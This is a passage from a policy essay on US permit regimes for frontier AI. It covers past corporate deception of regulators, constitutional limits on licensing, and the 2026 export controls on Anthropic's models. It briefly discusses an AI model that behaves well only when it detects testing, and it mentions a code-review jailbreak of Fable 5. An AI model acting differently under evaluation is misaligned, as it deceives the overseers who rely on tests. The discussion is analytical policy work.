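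The officials learned about the change only after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. A second crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the number of deaths to 346.

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms of an agreement. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms in December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion. The same judge dismissed the charge in November, although he doubted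 that this served the public interest.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was the only individual to stand trial for the deception. In November 2016, after MCAS surprised him in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS and that the company had made him a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle civil claims that he had misled investors after the crashes.

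As the word "unknowingly" indicates, Forkner's earlier statements were not lies when he made them, so the case depended on what he did after learning the truth. The same problem would arise with AI. An explicit duty to correct the statements would have given prosecutors a simpler charge than fraud.

### Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of certain nuclear reactors about cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid. The FirstEnergy subsidiary that ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not want to shut down for an inspection before its planned refuelling the next spring. It told the NRC that its earlier inspections had been good enough, but deposits of boric acid had kept inspectors from seeing much of the lid. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year, but the agency relied on the company's assurances and let the plant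 run until mid-February.

In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found that acid had eaten a roughly football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure water.

The NRC fined the company $5.45 million. In January 2006 the company admitted that its employees had knowingly misled the agency, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The government prosecuted David Geisen, an engineering manager; Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer; and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had helped prepare the answers. Juries convicted Geisen and Siemaszko and acquitted Cook. Both convicted men received probation and fines of less than $10,000, and Geisen also spent four months confined to his home.

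The NRC had separately banned Geisen from nuclear work for five years. In 2009 one of its licensing boards overturned the ban because the agency's staff had not proved that he actually knew his statements were false. The jury in his criminal trial, however, had been allowed to convict him for deliberately avoiding the truth. If a permit law left deliberate ignorance out of its rules on bans, a person convicted of a felony could likewise remain eligible to sign the next application.

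The plant reopened after two years, and in 2015 the NRC extended its licence to 2037.

### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, an Indian company, sold generic medicines in the United States. Drug makers must test whether their products remain stable over time and report the results to the FDA. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the company, reviewed its data at his superior's request and found widespread fabrication. The superior took the findings to members of the board. Both men later left the company, and Thakur contacted the FDA in August 2005.

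The FDA inspected one of Ranbaxy's Indian factories in 2006, and federal agents searched the company's New Jersey offices a year later. In 2008 the FDA blocked imports of about 30 products from two factories. In February 2009 it applied its policy on untrustworthy applicants to one of those factories, at Paonta Sahib, and stopped reviewing applications that relied on the factory's data. The company could still win other approvals, and in November 2011 the FDA allowed it to sell the first independent generic version of Lipitor, one of the best-selling drugs in history, made at a plant in New Jersey.

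Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013, including four counts of making false statements to the FDA. It had reported false dates for stability tests. Some were run weeks or months later than it claimed, and others that should have been months apart were run on the same day or within a few days of each other. The false reports dated from 2006 and 2007, after Thakur had gone to the FDA. The company paid $500 million, including $150 million in the criminal case, and prosecutors charged no individuals. Thakur received a reward of about $49 million for his part in the civil case.

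### What the four cases show

| Case | Time until exposure | What exposed it | Individuals in American courts | What happened to the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | About 7 years of sales | A university's road tests, then an employee | 2 pleaded guilty and went to prison | Stopped selling the diesels, kept selling other cars |
| Boeing | About 2 years | A fatal crash | 1 acquitted | Aircraft grounded for 20 months, then allowed to fly |
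| Davis-Besse | About 6 months | Repair work during an inspection | 2 convicted, 1 acquitted | Reactor shut for 2 years, licence later extended |
| Ranbaxy | At least a year after managers knew | A former manager | None | Imports from some factories blocked, other approvals continued |

Outside testing, physical damage or an insider exposed the deception in each of these four cases, and no regulator discovered it by reading the application. Davis-Besse is the most encouraging of the four because the NRC had insisted on an inspection that the company wanted to delay, but a more suspicious agency would have closed the plant earlier.

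All four companies made a deal instead of going to trial. Of the six people who reached a verdict or a guilty plea in American courts, two went to prison, both from Volkswagen. None of the six had run their company. Supporters of the settlements can argue that the deals brought in money quickly, paid victims and imposed outside supervision without years of appeals. Senior executives may also have known less than their critics assume. Still, a company cannot pay to end the prosecution of its engineers, and prosecutors find more evidence against the people who wrote the emails and drafted the reports. A certification would help correct this imbalance, because at least one important document would have a senior person's name on it.

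The regulators did not permanently close any of these businesses either. Each company made something the public wanted, and closing it would have harmed innocent workers and customers. Temporary stops were more common, and they were expensive. An AI agency would probably act similarly, so a developer has more reason to worry about losing its permit for several months than about losing it permanently.

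Four famous scandals cannot show how often companies lie to regulators or get away with it, because deceptions that stay secret never appear in a list like this. The list may also understate how long deceptions last, since the longest ones may still be undiscovered. Nor can the cases show whether harsher penalties would have prevented the lies, because there is no comparison with similar companies under a different law. The agreed statements of facts are useful, but lawyers negotiated them, and they may leave out conduct that neither side wanted to argue about. These cases are also famous partly because the harm or the penalties were so large. Smaller deceptions that an inspector catches in a week and that end with a warning might give a more favourable picture of regulation.

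### Where AI differs

Only a few companies build frontier models, so an agency could keep inspectors at every leading laboratory. Those inspectors could still miss problems, as the NRC inspectors stationed at Davis-Besse did when they failed to recognise the damage. Having few companies also makes each one harder to punish. Suspending one of three American leaders would remove a large part of the industry, perhaps including models that the government uses. If Boeing had lost its certificate, airlines and passengers could not have switched to Airbus quickly, and regulators had to take that into account. An AI agency would need smaller sanctions that it was willing to use, such as a freeze on new approvals.

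Releases also come much faster. If a developer releases a major model every four months, a deception that lasts as long as Volkswagen's would cover 21 models. Even six months, as at Davis-Besse, would be long enough to replace the model. A criminal trial would then concern a product that nobody uses any more, although the people who lied about it might still be running the company. A freeze on pending applications would take effect much sooner, because it needs no conviction.

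Removing or blocking the product worked in the older cases but may not be possible for AI. Volkswagen bought back cars, airlines parked their aircraft, and the FDA stopped shipments at the border. None of these remedies is available once a developer has published a model's weights, so statements in an application to publish weights deserve closer checking beforehand than statements about a model that stays on the company's servers. Publication does help enforcement in one way, because anyone can test the weights, much as the West Virginia researchers could test any Volkswagen they could borrow. With a model that runs only on the company's servers, outsiders depend on the company to give them the same version that customers use, and with an internal model they may have no access at all.

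Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the nearest parallel to a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it, but the evidence would be different. People designed the car's software to recognise a test, and investigators could find the code and the emails about it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and engineers can't simply read its weights to find out why it behaved well.

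## Constitutional limits and the danger of abuse

The government can clearly require a carmaker to get a certificate before it sells a car. An AI developer, unlike a carmaker, could object to such a requirement on First Amendment grounds, because its product is software that writes text and the First Amendment limits the government's power to license speech. The developer would argue that code and model weights are speech, and that a permit requirement is therefore a prior restraint, a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so the developer would ask the court to strike down the permit law. Each part of this argument has some support, but the developer needs all of them to hold to win.

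### Are code and weights speech?

The most relevant cases concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of strong encryption software and required a licence to post it online, where foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him, holding that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be expression and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the ruling is not binding. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit also treated source code as protected speech in law professor Peter Junger's case, but added that courts should consider what the code does.

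In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights. Nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and read the Bernstein decision as denying it protection. The Bernstein panel expressed no opinion on object code, so the comparison has less support than they suggest.

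A developer could reply that nobody can read the grooves of a record either, yet the government could not ban a record because of its songs. The analogy is imperfect because a developer, unlike the musician who chose the songs, does not choose most of what its model writes. Mark and Scher do expect courts to protect text that people create with a model by treating it as the user's own speech, partly because the First Amendment also protects listeners. Judges have barely begun to consider this. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case.

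Even if weights are speech, the government may still regulate what they do. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a magazine from posting it because the order targeted the program's function. A year earlier the same court had upheld a registration requirement for the seller of a program that told customers when to trade currency futures. The seller had advised customers to follow the program mechanically, so it worked more like a machine than a newsletter. So does a model that operates laboratory equipment or breaks into computers.

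### Is a permit an unlawful prior restraint?

American hostility to prior restraint came partly from the English system of licensing printers. The modern rule is strictest when the government tries to stop a particular publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

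If courts applied Stewart's test to AI permits, they would uphold few refusals, because the danger is usually only predicted. But Mark and Scher argue that a permit system is an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if it has certain safeguards. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Officials need clear standards and must decide promptly, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the government must justify any refusal.

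The most troublesome requirement is that the government justify a refusal. Drug-style approval puts the burden on the applicant instead, but if *Freedman* applied in full, doubt would count in favour of release. The 2024 CAIP bill would probably fail this test, because a developer gets no permit unless the panel is satisfied, and the agency's scoring rules would be hard to overturn in court.

So a lot depends on whether *Freedman* applies to AI. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large gatherings in parks without all the *Freedman* safeguards, because the rule had nothing to do with what people said there. An AI permit is harder to classify. A rule requiring a company to protect its weights from theft is content-neutral, but testing whether a model explains how to make a pathogen requires examining the text it writes.

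Mark and Scher think that preventing bioweapon instructions is closer to regulating conduct than to censorship, and contrast it with the refusal of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They acknowledge that a court might disagree. They also note that training a model to pass one test can change its answers on other subjects. For example, when researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models became malicious in unrelated conversations. A developer could therefore argue that a safety test indirectly censors lawful speech.

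If a court treated a test as content-based, the government would have to show that the test was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It could probably do this for biological weapons. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful ways to settle disputes, and did not require proof that the groups involved were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect loss of control to be a harder case because some judges may find it too speculative, though the incidents of 2026 should make it seem less speculative.

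### Training, publishing weights and selling access

A developer's free-speech claim is weakest against a training permit, because training doesn't communicate anything to anyone and a large data centre is more like a factory than a printing press. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that a law requiring building permits is rarely an effective means of censorship. The developer's best counterargument may be a 1983 case in which the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out newspapers. A training permit that depended on a model's expected political views would raise the same concern, but one based on security and the amount of computation probably would not.

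The free-speech claim is much stronger when a developer wants to publish weights for anyone to download. Bernstein wanted to do the same with his program, and many people who publish weights do so to let other researchers study them. But the government also has its best reason to act in advance here, since nobody can recall the copies. A permit law would be safer in court if it covered only the weights and left scientific papers alone. Mark and Scher think courts would treat a rule classifying AI research as secret the same way as the order against *The Progressive*, so the government would need hard evidence of imminent danger.

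Paid access falls between these two. The company sells a service, but its customers use it to write and get information, and a refused permit affects all of them. The closest recent case is probably TikTok's. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market, although about 170 million Americans used it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, treated the law as content-neutral and accepted the government's national security reasons. A court that followed this approach would probably uphold a permit requirement for paid access if the criteria concerned dangerous capabilities.

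### Vague crimes

A separate constitutional rule forbids laws so vague that people cannot tell what they prohibit or officials can enforce them however they like. Courts apply it more strictly to crimes than to civil penalties. The Supreme Court explained why in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), where it upheld an Illinois village's ordinance requiring shops to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", with a maximum fine of $500. The Court reasoned that businesses can plan ahead and ask officials what a rule means, and that mistakes matter less when the penalty is civil. It added that requiring proof that the violator acted knowingly can make up for some vagueness, but that a law which threatens speech needs to be clearer.

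Courts are less tolerant of vague laws when the penalty is prison. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a federal law that imposed a minimum of 15 years on some repeat offenders. The law counted earlier crimes that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury", and judges had to decide how risky a typical version of each crime was, whatever the defendant had done. The Court did not doubt laws under which a jury judges the risk of real conduct. An offence of leaving a required monitor switched off is therefore fairly safe from challenge, while an offence of training a model of a type that tends to be dangerous would be open to it.

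The CAIP bill's high-concern tier is vague. It includes systems "at or very near the frontier", and a developer could face at least ten years in prison for breaking the conditions of a permit that it needs only because of that phrase. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much clearer, even if it measures danger less well. To keep the flexibility of the looser definition, a drafter could require the agency to notify a developer in writing that its model needs a permit, and make the felony apply only after that notice. The developer could then challenge the notice in court without first risking prison.

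### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Congress cannot write a technical standard for every new model, so a permit law would have to leave many decisions to officials. Two lines of cases limit how Congress may delegate those decisions.

One limit is how much power a statute gives an agency. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, although Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term. Under the related major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorisation for decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that this covers AI permits, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. A law that vaguely told the Commerce Department to "promote safe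 AI" would not let it block releases unless Congress also granted that power explicitly.

The other question is whether Congress has given away too much of its power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a conservative group challenged the fees that fund telephone and internet service for rural areas, schools and poorer customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate, based on figures from a private company. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three, because Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and the FCC kept control of the company. Proposals like the MONITOR Act, in which private organisations would do the evaluating, are therefore more likely to survive such a challenge if a federal official makes the final decision than if a private verifier's refusal can keep a model off the market.

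The Court might demand more when an agency's decision determines who goes to prison. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", and people went to prison for making it. But the justices did not decide whether Congress has to give clearer guidance for crimes than for other rules. The July 2026 FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives, is cautious on this point. Officials could raise its computation and revenue thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt companies but not bring new ones under the law. This would protect developers but leave the agency unable to respond if a small training run produced a dangerous model.

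Speed is another difficulty. A major federal rule may spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and up to 90 more days in a second review. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting drafting, while the July bill gives officials 180 days to issue its main rules. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from both the reviews and the comment period. The exemption would help the agency keep up with new models, but it would also remove the steps through which outsiders learn what officials plan to do.

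### Permission without a permit law

In June 2026 the government gained considerable control over two companies' releases without any of this legislation. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 directs officials to build a secret benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", but the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

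Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that night that the company had decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

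According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its complaint about procedure does not depend on how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts", and that the government had not followed such a process here.

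The government later let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Permit holders usually accept such conditions under a statute that also sets out how to contest them.

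### Is it licensing in fact?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can use them. Its main evidence is that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the action against Anthropic. The think tank contends that a programme is not really voluntary when companies have just seen what can happen to a developer that displeases the government.

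The think tank also points to the secrecy of the arrangement. In August the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework the executive order had called for but declined to publish it. In theory, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Suspicion about the government's motives was not far-fetched, because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had been trying since February to label a supply chain risk. However, the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

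Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains how the pressure on developers works even without threats. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, and early access for trusted partners is commercially valuable. A developer could decline and bet that the government would do nothing, but Reddy thinks this unlikely after June.

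The government answers that the framework is optional and the controls were a response to a specific security problem. Officials worried that military or intelligence agencies in China and Russia could misuse the models. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as an effort to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The controls ended in less than three weeks, which suggests they were not a standing requirement.

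On paper, the order and the controls are consistent. The disclaimer applies only to what the order's own section authorises, and the controls came from export law, which lets the department require licences. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for the two models. Anthropic had therefore faced a real licensing requirement for 18 days, though legally it concerned only foreign access. Developers of every other model remained free to proceed if they heard nothing from the government, so the present system is closer to an emergency power than to a permit.

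Informal pressure can violate the First Amendment too. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent booksellers' suppliers lists of objectionable books and thanked them in advance for cooperating. The commission could not ban books, but police officers visited afterwards, and a distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful system of prior restraint. If a court accepted that releasing a model is speech, a developer could argue that complying with a government "request" to delay release is no more voluntary than the distributor's cooperation was. The developer would still need evidence of a threat, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill is unlikely to sue.

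### How the July FRONTIER Act would confine emergency power

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that even if the June controls were justified, officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. Bullock makes this criticism despite wanting stronger federal oversight of AI. Export law makes the problem worse because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on court review.

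Section 8 of the July bill would set up a procedure for halting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk:

| Stage | Time limit | What the Secretary of Commerce must do |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | 45 days at most | Give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Hearing | Developer applies within 10 days, and the Secretary decides within 30 days of the application | Share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it |
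| Final order | 90 days, renewable | Write down the facts and reasons, and make a new finding for each renewal |
| Request to lift an order | 14 days | Give written reasons for any refusal |

The order must also state what would lead the Secretary to lift it. Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the public would get each final order, redacted if necessary. A developer that applied for a hearing on the day it received a provisional order would have a decision by day 30, and the order would lapse by day 37 unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. The Secretary could not reissue the same provisional order without materially different facts.

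These limits are real, but courts would apply them late. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Under this procedure, Anthropic would have received reasons for the June controls and could have asked for a hearing. But the controls lasted 18 days, so they would probably have ended before a judge could consider whether the evidence was good enough. Mark and Scher think courts would accept some delay of this sort in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food before giving the owner a hearing. Mark and Scher expect an ordinary revocation to require a hearing first.

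The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. A developer that ignored the order instead of challenging it could not argue later, in an enforcement case, that the order was invalid. The Supreme Court accepted a similar rule in 1944, when it upheld convictions for selling beef above wartime price limits. The rule makes sense if the danger is real, but because wilful defiance carries a prison term, the developer needs a fair chance to sue early.

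The bill's definitions give the Secretary more discretion than its title suggests. The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk, the Secretary could claim that a risk is present today even if the harm might be years away. Final orders could also continue indefinitely, 90 days at a time. Requiring that the harm itself be likely within a stated period, such as a year, would bring the definition closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

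An exclusivity clause would prevent officials from bypassing this procedure. No one in the executive branch, including the President, could restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk except under section 8, and a developer could sue to stop any other attempt. This is probably the bill's most important protection against abuse, but it depends on the reason the government gives. Officials who cited espionage, or who sent a letter like June's with no specific reason, could argue that the clause did not apply. The clause also would not stop the government from withholding contracts or applying other pressure. A stronger clause would cover any restriction based on what a model can do, whatever reason officials gave.

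Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would still let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues' summary does not mention written findings, the 45-day and 90-day limits, special rules for court review or an exclusivity clause, so it does not establish whether the revision keeps them. If the revision kept the power but dropped the limits, it would be much more dangerous than the July version.

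### Would a permit law restrain officials or empower them?

A good permit law would restrain officials more than they were restrained in June. They would have to apply published criteria, give reasons and defend a refusal in court. The criteria would also let a developer compare its treatment with a rival's, which it could not do without them. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before it would connect her to the water supply, though it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue for irrational discrimination. Mark and Scher think an AI developer would rarely win such a case, but the possibility gives an agency a reason to record why it treated two companies differently.

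The opposite view is that a permit gives officials power over every release, including those they would never have bothered to stop. Officials could keep a model off the market by not acting on its application. A president who wanted a company to change how its model talks about politics might only have to hint that the permit could be delayed. Courts would have difficulty preventing this because a frightened company will often comply and deny that anyone pressured it.

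Broadcasting gives some support to this fear. American television stations need federal licences, and the law forbids the FCC to censor them. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly suggested that stations could face trouble over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended his show within hours, though it brought him back the following week. The FCC had not revoked any licence or opened a case. Decades of statutes and court decisions had not removed the leverage the FCC had through its control of licences.

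Still, the absence of a permit law did not protect Anthropic in June. The danger of abuse is greatest if Congress adds a permit requirement but leaves the informal powers in place, because an administration could then use whichever has fewer limits. A permit law is more likely to restrain officials if it replaces those powers and forbids the agency to consider a model's political slant. The law should also cover cases where the agency fails to rule on an application. Letting the developer ask a court to order a decision within days, with the model on hold until then, is a better remedy than automatic approval after a deadline. Officials should also have to publish every contact with the White House about a pending application. That would not stop a determined president, but it would make a political favour harder to pass off as a technical judgement.
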